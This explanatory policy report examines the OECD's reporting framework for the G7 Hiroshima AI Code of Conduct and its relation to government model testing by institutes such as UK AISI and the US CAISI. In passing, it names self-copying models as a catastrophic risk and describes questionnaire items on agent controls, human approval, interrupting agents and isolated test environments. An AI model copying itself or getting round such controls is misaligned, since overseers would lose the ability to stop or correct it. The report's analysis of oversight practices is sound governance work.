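# The OECD reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct and government testing of AI models

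## What are the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and government model testing?

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct is a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Group of Seven (G7) published it in October 2023. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, has run a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the Code. The OECD publishes their answers without checking the substance.

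Government model testing is a separate practice that developed over the same years. State institutes, chiefly in the United Kingdom and the United States, get access to a company's AI model, sometimes before its public release, and measure for themselves what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Both the tests and the questionnaire give people outside a company information about its models that they could not easily find out alone, but the questionnaire relies on the company's own answers.

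### The Code and its 11 actions

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their May 2023 summit, under Japan's presidency, according to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024). The Code followed on 30 October, the date given on the European Commission's web page, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). Reuters, which saw the document in advance, reported that governments wanted to limit AI's risks and possible misuse. On 1 December, the G7's digital and technology ministers endorsed a wider policy framework that includes the Code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe that framework as the first package of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed on.

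The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* defines "advanced AI systems" loosely, as including "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. The G7 set no threshold of computing power or test score above which a system counts as advanced, so a company has to judge for itself whether the Code applies to it.

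In brief, the 11 actions are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses suit them.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
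6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on reducing risks.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them.
11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property.

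Under action 1, the G7 asks developers to use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", such as red-teaming. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find out how someone could make it fail or do harm. The testing should take place in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, especially before release. To support this testing, developers should also keep track of their datasets, processes and decisions.

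Under the Code of Conduct, developers should pay attention to both catastrophic and social risks. The catastrophic risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The social risks include discrimination, loss of privacy and disinformation. The last risk listed is a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or community.

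The Code has included independent testing from the start, but it does not specify who the outside tester should be, how much access the tester should get, whether the tester may publish, or what should follow from a bad result. A university laboratory, a hired security firm and a state institute could all fit the wording. None of the 11 actions gives a government the role of tester, probably in part because the first state institutes appeared only days after the Code did.

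Under Action 3, the G7 asks developers to publish a transparency report with every significant new release. The suggested contents include details of safety evaluations, significant limits on performance, effects on society, and the results of red-teaming. Many developers already publish a similar document called a system card, which sets out one model's capabilities, tests, limits and safeguards. A transparency report accompanies a single release, whereas an organisation's answers to the OECD questionnaire describe its practices in general.

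Under action 4, developers should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The recipients include other developers and "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". This request to share information is the Code's closest link to government testing. It includes protection for intellectual property and does not require developers to hand over a model.

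### From a promise of monitoring to a questionnaire

The G7 presented the Code as guidance for developers while governments worked out more lasting rules. It also promised to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help hold organisations to account. A working form followed about fifteen months later.

Under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024 and issued what people usually call the Trento Declaration. In it, the G7 undertook to develop, with the OECD's support, mechanisms for monitoring how organisations that have chosen to commit to the Code apply it. The ministers wanted to foster accountability and to understand what effect the Code was having. By the time G7 leaders met in Apulia that June, the mechanism had become a "reporting framework", according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence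 process reporting framework* (2024). This narrowed the plan, because monitoring could have included inspection by outsiders, whereas in a reporting framework each organisation gives an account of itself.

The OECD drafted the questionnaire with G7 governments and outside experts, then piloted it from 19 July to 6 September 2024. Those dates come from the joint statement from the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024); the UK government gives the start date as 9 July, which looks like a mistake. Twenty organisations from 10 countries took part: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. No organisations from France or Italy took part, even though Italy held the G7 presidency. The participants included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, universities, research institutions and firms that sell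 compliance and auditing services.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* summarises the OECD Secretariat's report of 23 December 2024, which describes what pilot participants thought of the draft. Participants approved of the Code's coverage of the main areas of risk management. They wanted fewer repetitive questions, clearer instructions and definitions, and a better fit with other voluntary reporting schemes. They also worried about who would use their answers and how confidential material would be handled. Confidentiality is a difficult issue for a public questionnaire about safety, because developers often have good reason to withhold the details that would be most informative about a dangerous capability.

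After the pilot, the G7 planned to introduce an online form, a shorter text and a brand to identify participating organisations. It also planned to compare the framework with existing reporting frameworks "to prevent duplication". The published plans did not mention overlap with government tests.

The OECD opened the finished framework on 7 February 2025, according to its *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future of AI governance* (2025). Thirteen companies, seven of them Japanese, had already pledged to fill it in, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its launch statement, the OECD promised "comparable information" on how companies manage AI risks and invited first reports by 15 April. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in *Reporting Framework* that the OECD published the first 19 companies' answers that month. The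 OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that a second version, which opened in May 2026, also invites organisations that deploy or provide advanced AI systems without developing them.

### The government testing institutes

The history of government model testing begins in the same week as the Code. In the first days of November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute there. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The institute is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

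According to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The headline of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In the autumn of 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. The evaluations it published up to the summer of 2026 still carry the name CAISI.

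The center's work has changed less than its name. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its stated focus is "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The G7's Code lists several of the same risks, but it also lists discrimination and privacy, which are not among the center's stated tasks.

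It is also small and in some disarray. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Officials may still find unpublished results useful, but readers can't use them to check a company's account of itself.

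Other governments set up institutes too, and in November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. The network's membership was the same when it met in Seoul in July 2026. Two G7 countries, Germany and Italy, take part only through the European Union.

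The network has no power over developers. Its members compare methods, and at the time of the Seoul meeting they completed their first joint guidance on how to carry out an evaluation. An evaluation is a structured measurement of an AI model. A tester decides what to find out, chooses or builds a set of tasks, runs the model on them and scores the results. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers the choice of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the settings that make two evaluations comparable, and "capability elicitation", which means working to get a model's best performance so that a low score reflects the model's limits rather than a poor test. Red-teaming is less uniform because the attacker changes tactics as the system responds. Japan's AI Safety Institute adopted a red-teaming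 guide in September 2024 to help developers find and fix weaknesses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AISI Guide to red teaming methodology on AI safety*.

Testers can test a model or a system. A model is the trained program itself, while a system is the model plus the filters, tools and interface that surround it in a product. A result for one may not hold for the other, so Singapore's institute has written for the network on how to test systems as opposed to models. Testing done before the public can use the model is called pre-deployment testing.

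### Duplicate, substitute or complement

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answer the OECD's questionnaire and also give government institutes access to their models. There are three hypotheses to test about how these two practices relate.

A report *duplicates* a test if it gives the same information. Suppose a developer reported that a model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, and included the scores. If an institute then ran the same tasks and got the same scores, a reader of the report would learn little from the institute's results except that someone else had checked.

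Verification means that someone other than the reporting organisation has checked that a statement is true. Two documents can contain identical figures even if only one has been verified.

A report *substitutes* for a test if it makes the test unnecessary, even if the two differ in content. For example, an institute with few staff might reasonably skip a test because a developer's report included a convincing account of outside audits. Tests can also substitute for reports. If institutes tested every important model and published everything, a government might stop asking companies for reports.

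Reports and tests *complement* each other if each makes the other more useful. A report could help testers by showing which risks a developer had not examined, and test results could help readers judge how far to believe the report. If only one helped the other, the case for calling them complements would be weaker.

The answer may differ between parts of the questionnaire, and for some parts none of the three will fit. For example, a company's account of how it watermarks images has no obvious bearing on a test of whether its model can break into a computer network.

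## How is a report written, checked and published?

To start a report, someone at the organisation creates an account on the OECD's website and enters a name, a job title and a work email address, which the OECD uses to authenticate the answers. The main condition for taking part is location. Under the rules for version 1, an organisation must come from an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international partnership on AI policy linked to the OECD, or a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. Infosys, for example, reports from India, which belongs to GPAI but not to the OECD.

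The OECD sets no minimum size for applicants, and its published checks do not include whether an applicant's AI is "advanced". Its list of reports includes one from a Korean preparatory school as well as those from Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Filling in the form

In version 1, the organisation then answers 39 questions in seven sections. Each section heading in the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, lists the actions of the Code that the section covers. Version 2.0 has fewer numbered questions but keeps the same sections and matches them to the same actions.

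| Section | Actions of the Code | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
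| 6. Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 7. Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 39 | 31 |

The OECD links the actions to whole sections rather than single questions, so a reader who wants to know how a company applies action 1, on finding and reducing risks before release, has to look through sections 1, 2 and 6. The total of 39 questions understates the work, because some of them contain several questions. Question 1e, for example, covers risk metrics, channels for reporting vulnerabilities and rewards for people who disclose them, and question 2g, on information security, has five parts.

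The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that completing a report takes 3 to 4 hours, depending on how easily an organisation can find the information and coordinate internally. That looks low, given that the first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) published by the Brookings Institution. The estimate probably assumes that most of the text already exists in policies and system cards. To help with coordination, the OECD offers a Word copy that colleagues can share, and organisations can save an unfinished draft online.

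The OECD set no page limit for version 1 and let each organisation decide whether to write about its practices as a whole, particular models, or both.

Before submitting, the organisation ticks a box to confirm that its answers are "accurate and truthful at the time of submission", to the best of its knowledge. This attestation covers what is in the report, so a company that leaves out an unfavourable test result has not broken it, as long as the answers it does give are true.

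The OECD then publishes the full report under the organisation's name, so the organisation must keep confidential and proprietary material out of its answers. Anyone can search the published reports by keyword, country or reporting period.

Organisations can file at any time, but publication may lag. *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 blog post by OECD staff, counts 31 reports filed under version 2.0 between June and September. The OECD's *Browse Reports* gives 2 October as the publication date for all 31. If that date is right, a report filed in June waited at least three months, long enough for a leading developer to release a new model.

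An organisation must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months, according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ). The OECD may also ask for extra submissions in between. Its announcements, however, only "invite" organisations to update their reports each year.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD's permanent staff, called the Secretariat, check that the reporting organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that supporting materials such as links are accessible. The Secretariat says it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

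These are clerical checks, and a thin report can pass them. In the first round, several organisations marked questions "not applicable", and about a third of the reports referred readers to earlier answers instead of giving new ones, as Bogen and colleagues found. A working link can lead to a page with little on it. The company can also rewrite or delete the page later, and readers then can't tell from the report what the page contained at the time of filing.

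The OECD's procedure does not include substantive checks of what companies say about government testing. If a company writes that UK AISI tested its latest model and found no serious problem, the OECD can publish the claim without asking UK AISI to confirm it.

The OECD has made its disclaimer stricter. For version 1, it made organisations responsible for accuracy and told them that they "should not" include confidential data. By November 2026, it stated that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content before publication, that organisations are "solely responsible" for it, and that they "must not" include sensitive information. Each organisation also confirms that it has the internal authorisations it needs and accepts responsibility for anything it discloses by accident. These changes protect the OECD from blame for a leak, but they also give cautious company lawyers another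 reason to cut detailed answers.

The OECD may request "additional non-public supporting information", which could let it look more closely at the substance of a report. In principle, a company could respond with an audit or a confidential letter from a government institute. But the FAQ gives no criteria for these requests and no account of what the Secretariat would do with the material, and there is no public example of such a request. Since the Secretariat has ruled out verifying substance, it may want the option mainly for clerical matters, such as confirming where an organisation is based.

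### The HAIP Brand and how to lose it

An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire joins the HAIP Brand. The OECD displays its name, logo and report on a dedicated page. According to the OECD's *HAIP Brand*, the Brand's own logo has a pink cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots in the form of a neural network.

The OECD states that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or AI systems, or certify that it complies with the Code. On the Brand's page, however, the OECD promotes the Brand as a commitment to "transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices". Someone who sees the logo without the disclaimer could easily mistake it for a seal of approval, although the organisation has only answered a questionnaire.

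Under the FAQ, the OECD may delist an organisation on any of four grounds:

1. The organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.
2. It has not completed the questionnaire in over a year.
3. It does not respond in time to a request for an extra submission.
4. It has acted in a way that is "not in line with its submission", or it gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

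The ground for removal concerning conduct covers much more than the Secretariat checks, and it makes the report partly a promise. For example, a developer might report a policy of outside testing before every major release, then skip the testing for its next model. It could lose its listing even though the report was honest when filed.

The promise would be hard to enforce. The FAQ does not identify who would investigate, how anyone could complain, what would count as proof or whether the organisation could appeal. Because the Secretariat does not check the substance of reports, the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a journalist, a former employee or a government institute whose test contradicted the report. The penalty is also light. A delisted organisation would lose its place on a web page and might suffer some damage to its reputation. Inside Global Tech, a blog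 by the law firm Covington, pointed out at the launch that neither the Code nor the framework rests on binding law.

The yearly deadline does not seem to be strict, and there is no public sign that the OECD has delisted anyone. At the end of November 2026, its list of reports still included at least eight organisations whose latest report was more than a year old, among them Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and the Israeli developer ai21. Five of the eight, including Amazon and SoftBank, had pledged in May to file under version 2.0. The list works as an archive, so an old entry does not prove that an organisation is still under the Brand. However, Microsoft and OpenAI also went well past 12 months. Both filed in April 2025, and their next reports are for the third quarter of 2026. The OECD was rewriting the questionnaire in the meantime, which would explain some patience.

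These rules probably still apply, although that is not entirely clear. The FAQ is headed "Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0", and in March 2026 the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page was still inviting organisations to join that pilot. But the FAQ was online unchanged in June, after the launch, and its rules on checks and delisting match those of version 1 almost word for word. The heading is probably a banner for the whole website, since it also appears above OpenAI's report from April 2025. The newer disclaimer still states that the Brand is not an endorsement or a certificate.

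The FAQ obliges organisations to answer all questions. This rule fits version 2.0 badly, because the new questionnaire recommends many questions only for certain kinds of organisation and often offers "not applicable" as an answer. A completeness check can therefore catch fewer omissions than before.

### Two questions about testing

Two questions in version 1 bear most directly on testing. In question 1c, the OECD asks organisations to describe how they test, for example by red-teaming, whether a model or system is fit to move "beyond the development stage". In question 1f, it asks whether and how they use "external independent expertise" to identify and assess risks. That question also covers ways for third parties to report risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

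A developer about to release a new model could answer question 1c with a single sentence saying that it red-teams its models internally and externally before release. The Secretariat would count the question as answered, but the reader would not know which model the company meant, what the testers looked for or whether they found anything.

In a full answer, the developer would name the model and say who tested it, for how long and with what access. Access matters because a tester who can switch off a model's safety filters may find abilities that the filters hide. The developer would also list the risks it tested for, give the tasks and scores, and state what result would have delayed the release. If the tests led to changes, the developer would describe them and report whether retesting confirmed that they worked.

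The minimum answer to question 1f is "yes" plus a mention of outside experts and a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws. A full answer would identify the experts and explain who paid them, who chose what to test and whether they were free to publish. It would also summarise their findings, including any the company disputed. If the experts included a government institute, the company would name it and give the model version it received and the dates.

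Some of this, such as detailed results on biological weapons, has to stay out of a public document. But the tester's name, the length of the test and the kind of access the tester had are usually far less sensitive, and knowing them would make it much easier for a reader to judge how seriously to take the result.

A report can contain both long and short answers. In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer to question 1c is several paragraphs long, mentions work with the American and British institutes, and links to system cards for more detail. The answer to question 1f is "Yes", followed by a reference to 1c.

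Part of the problem is the wording of the questions. Many in version 1 took the form "Does your organization do X?", and Bogen and colleagues found that this drew out little about what companies do. Question 1c is better than most because it begins with "Describe how", but the OECD does not ask there for a score, a tester's name or an example.

In version 1, the OECD does not ask for the result of a government test, or whether a government has tested a model. The closest question is 3a, which covers the contents of an organisation's public documents and lists the results of red-teaming and other tests as possible contents. A company can answer it by confirming that it publishes such results elsewhere. Question 3b is about how organisations share the outcome of evaluations with others, including governments, so it covers results that the company already holds. Version 1 has no place designed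 for cases in which a government does the testing and the company learns the result.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. Organisations from seven countries had piloted it. The main aim was to attract small and medium-sized firms and to reach "beyond large model developers" (OECD, 2026).

Respondents now begin by choosing their role. A model developer designs, builds and trains AI models. An application developer builds products or services that use those models, and a deployer puts those products into use in real settings. An organisation can choose more than one role, or "other". Each question in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has a label showing which roles it suits. For example, the question about sources of training data is for model developers,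 while the question about how users know they are dealing with AI is for application developers and deployers. The labels are only recommendations, and any respondent may answer any question. They address a problem with version 1, in which firms were unsure whether to write as developers or as deployers.

Most questions now have tick-boxes, often followed by a free-text question. *Inside AI risk management* explains that this combination lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. Counting was hard with version 1 because someone had to read dozens of pages of prose and decide whether two companies were describing the same practice. Bogen and colleagues had recommended this mix of structured and open questions in January 2026, along with separate guidance for different roles.

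Tick-boxes give readers less detail about testing. Question 1c of version 1, which asked organisations to describe how their testing works, has no direct successor in version 2.0. In question 2 of the new version, an organisation ticks the methods it uses from a long list that includes internal red-teaming, third-party red-teaming, public benchmarks and its own benchmarks. The follow-up questions are about how it decides to deploy a system and how it uses incident reports. A company can tick the same box whether it spent an afternoon or six months attacking its model. It can describe the extent of its testing under question 7, which covers risk management over an AI system's whole life, but the OECD does not specifically ask it to.

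The new form is more precise about test security. In version 1, the OECD asked how and when, "if at all", testing takes place in secure environments. Question 8 of version 2.0 has tick-boxes for specific measures, such as isolated test environments, limits on outbound internet access, and disabling or simulating high-impact capabilities during a test.

The questions on AI agents are new. An agent is an AI system that can act with some independence and use tools to reach a goal. The OECD asks whether organisations develop or deploy such systems and which controls they apply. The options include limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs. There is also a box for "Not currently implemented", which lets an organisation admit a gap. Elsewhere in the form, organisations can report whether they look for risks that arise when several agents interact,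 and whether they can interrupt an agent mid-task. *Governing agentic AI*, an OECD staff post of December 2026, says that asking directly gives readers a structured basis for comparing organisations.

Many questions also have a field for "Tools used / Metrics used". It connects the report to the OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, an online collection to which respondents can add their own tools. If a company names the benchmark it used, outside testers could run the same one, at least if it is public.

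Some additions go beyond the Hiroshima Code. Tick-boxes on testing in under-represented languages, and a question on publishing data about how people use AI, come from voluntary commitments that companies made in New Delhi. The form also overlaps with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report a mapping by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that these European rules also cover. Of those questions, 58% had strong or partial alignment with the rules, which is a little under half of the whole form. A company that has already prepared evidence for the EU can reuse much of it, though the OECD warns that filing a report does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

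The OECD calls version 2.0 "streamlined". That may be fair for a small deployer that can skip much of it, but it is doubtful for a large model developer, since the 31 numbered questions come with more than 40 lettered follow-ups. The OECD may want to know how large the burden is, because it also asks, optionally, for an estimate of the staff time and yearly expenses spent on compliance.

### How version 2.0 deals with external testing

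Government institutes first appear by name in question 2. An organisation that ticks "Independent third-party red teaming" then sees a further question: "Are any national AI safety / security institutes of the AISI network involved?" The same question appears again at the end of the list, with a yes-or-no choice. The second version gives a company somewhere to report an institute's involvement if the institute ran benchmarks on a model without red-teaming it, though the repetition looks like a drafting slip. The form uses the network's old name.

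The word "involved" is so broad that a company could reasonably answer yes whether UK AISI had spent weeks attacking an unreleased model or an institute had only advised on the design of a test. The OECD does not ask which institute took part, which model it saw, whether it saw the model before release, or what it found.

Government testing could also come up in four other places:

- In question 2.A, organisations describe how they decide to deploy a model or system. "Independent external testing" is one of the examples of evidence they might require.
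- In question 6, organisations mark whether they work with various groups to reduce wide-reaching risks, and whether they do so always or only as needed. AI safety institutes share a row with regulators and other public bodies, so a mark there does not show that an institute was the partner.
- In question 15.A, organisations tick the kinds of information they publish, including a summary of results from red-teaming and other testing before release. The OECD then asks for links.
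- In question 16, organisations choose the ways in which they share the results of evaluations. One option is direct engagement with AI safety institutes, civil society or academic partners. The follow-up, 16.A, has space to name the recipients.

Readers are most likely to learn of a government finding through the links under question 15.A. For example, the report can link to a developer's system card that describes what an institute found. A developer that chose not to publish the finding can still answer every question about testing truthfully.

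Bogen and colleagues had made a more demanding proposal, that each report show whether anyone had independently audited any part of it and, if so, who did the audit, when, and what they found. The OECD included no fields for this in version 2.0, but a company can volunteer the information in the optional comment box at the end of section 1.

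## Which organisations file reports, and why?

Organisations filed 25 reports under version 1 of the questionnaire, all in 2025. Version 2.0 lets organisations answer as developers, deployers or both, and had received 35 reports by the end of November 2026. The OECD put 31 of those online on 2 October and the other four during November.

### Why the counts differ

Published accounts put the first round at 19, 20, 24 or 25 reports, and each figure was correct at some point. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 at the end of April 2025. (The list under the announcement has 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice.) TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, brought the total to 20 on 28 May, and the OECD's main analysis of the round, *How are AI developers managing risks*, used those 20 reports when it came out that September. Reports from Milestone, Amazon,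 Hitachi and ABEJA appeared in October and November, so Bogen and colleagues counted 24. The last report, from Infosys, appeared on 29 December and brought the total to 25. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, still gave that total in May 2026 on its page *Hiroshima AI Process*.

The OECD's overview page confusingly lists the number of reports in the September analysis as 25. The 2024 pilot also had 20 participants, but that is a separate count.

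### Who filed

| Country | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (to end of November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France's jump from none to ten probably has a lot to do with its G7 presidency in 2026, the year the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Japan, where the Hiroshima process began, has supplied many of the reports in both rounds. Italy held the presidency in 2024, yet no Italian organisation has filed. No organisation has filed from the United Kingdom either, although the British government set up one of the first testing institutes.

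Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations filed again under version 2.0, and the other 19 of that version's 35 reports came from newcomers. Google is almost certainly among the 16. The OECD named it as one of the first 19 organisations to report, and Bogen and colleagues list its 2025 report at 28 pages. Its 2026 report appears to be the one American entry without a name.

Most first-round reporters were large. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues classified, 18 had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. Thirteen of the 16 organisations that returned are large, based on the same classification with Infosys added. The newcomers are more mixed, and include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, the software company OpenText, and little-known start-ups and consultancies.

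By Bogen and colleagues' count, eight of the first 24 organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. The other ten mixed the two or took some other approach. A few do work far removed from building advanced AI. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, and Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, described how it advises clients. Organisations in the second round use AI for purposes including legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces, and 26 of the 31 in the October batch build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD.

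The number of leading model developers filing reports has hardly changed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in 2025. All but Amazon filed again in 2026, as did Cohere for the first time, a Canadian company that trains its own large language models. The total number of reports rose by 40%, but nearly all the growth came from organisations that use or adapt other companies' models, or that advise on AI. A 2026 G7 text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications nonetheless welcomes a great expansion in private-sector involvement.

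### Pledges and absences

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names the 13 companies that pledged at the launch of version 1 to file reports. Twelve had reports online by 23 April, and Amazon's followed on 31 October.

Organisations have kept the pledges of May 2026 less often so far. The OECD (2026) listed 56 organisations, again including Google, that had promised a report under version 2.0. By the end of November, 21 of them had a report online. The 35 that did not included Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, Capgemini and Zalando.

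Some of these may still file. The OECD had encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September for its next review, but by November it was giving 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for its next analytical report. A company that had missed the first date therefore had little reason to hurry. Of the 35 organisations that did file, 14 had not pledged, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT, so the list of pledges was a poor guide to who would report.

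Several large developers appear in neither round. The OECD's location rule explains some of these absences, but not the American and French ones:

| Developer | Based in | Eligible? | Connection to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | Yes | Helped to shape version 1 |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | Helped to shape version 1; pledged in May 2026 |
| xAI | United States | Yes | No pledge in 2025 or 2026 |
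| Nvidia | United States | Yes | No pledge in 2025 or 2026 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | No | Its government supports the Hiroshima process |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.AI | China | No | None |

Meta and Mistral AI were among 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues point out that fewer than half of the 17 filed in the first round. A few, such as the French testing laboratory LNE and the non-profit SaferAI, had no large model of their own to report on. Meta and Mistral AI did not file, although both had large models and almost certainly knew about the scheme.

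As of January 2026, companies from the United Arab Emirates could not file reports, even though the country belongs to the HAIP Friends Group, a set of 57 countries and one region that support the process. Bogen and colleagues found 13 Friends Group countries with this problem, including Indonesia, Nigeria and Thailand. Companies from three of the 13, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, may be able to file if the European Union's adherence to the OECD's AI Recommendation covers its member states.

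China is not an OECD or GPAI member and does not adhere to the Recommendation, so the OECD's rules keep its developers out. Their absence matters because the leading ones publish little about safety elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that the nine Chinese companies in the table had released since 2021. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of the 31, the result was available at or before launch. The companies may have run tests that they kept private, but a public questionnaire could still add a good deal to what is known about them.

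### What companies want from a report

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to file reports. In April and May 2025, the three Japanese academics spoke online for 30 to 45 minutes with each of seven Japanese companies (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four American ones (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke anonymously and as individuals. In June, most of them attended a meeting at the University of Tokyo with government officials and academics.

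The other eight reporters did not take part, mostly because they did not reply. They included Anthropic and all five of the small and medium-sized organisations in the first batch. The findings therefore describe large companies, mainly Japanese ones. Some companies shared a session because of scheduling problems, and people may have been less frank about their motives in front of a competitor.

Companies had different readers in mind. Some wrote for the G7 and the OECD, to show that they were keeping up with international norms. Others wrote for national ministries and regulators, hoping to influence future rules or show they were ready for them. Firms that sell to other businesses expected clients to use the report when choosing a supplier, so they included more technical detail. Others wanted to reach the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs.

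Many interviewees also valued how reporting helped inside the company. To answer the questions, legal, security and research staff had to agree on what the company does, and they sometimes found that they had different ideas about it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites similar feedback from reporters about internal coordination. A company can get this benefit without publishing its answers, so it is a better explanation for filling in the questionnaire than for putting the answers online.

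The work required depended on how much a company had already written down. Some interviewees mainly rearranged public information, while others had to collect new data and prepare extra documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed. Interviewees were also unsure how much detail to give, and whether to describe single models or the whole company. These difficulties are a further reason to doubt the OECD's estimate of three to four hours.

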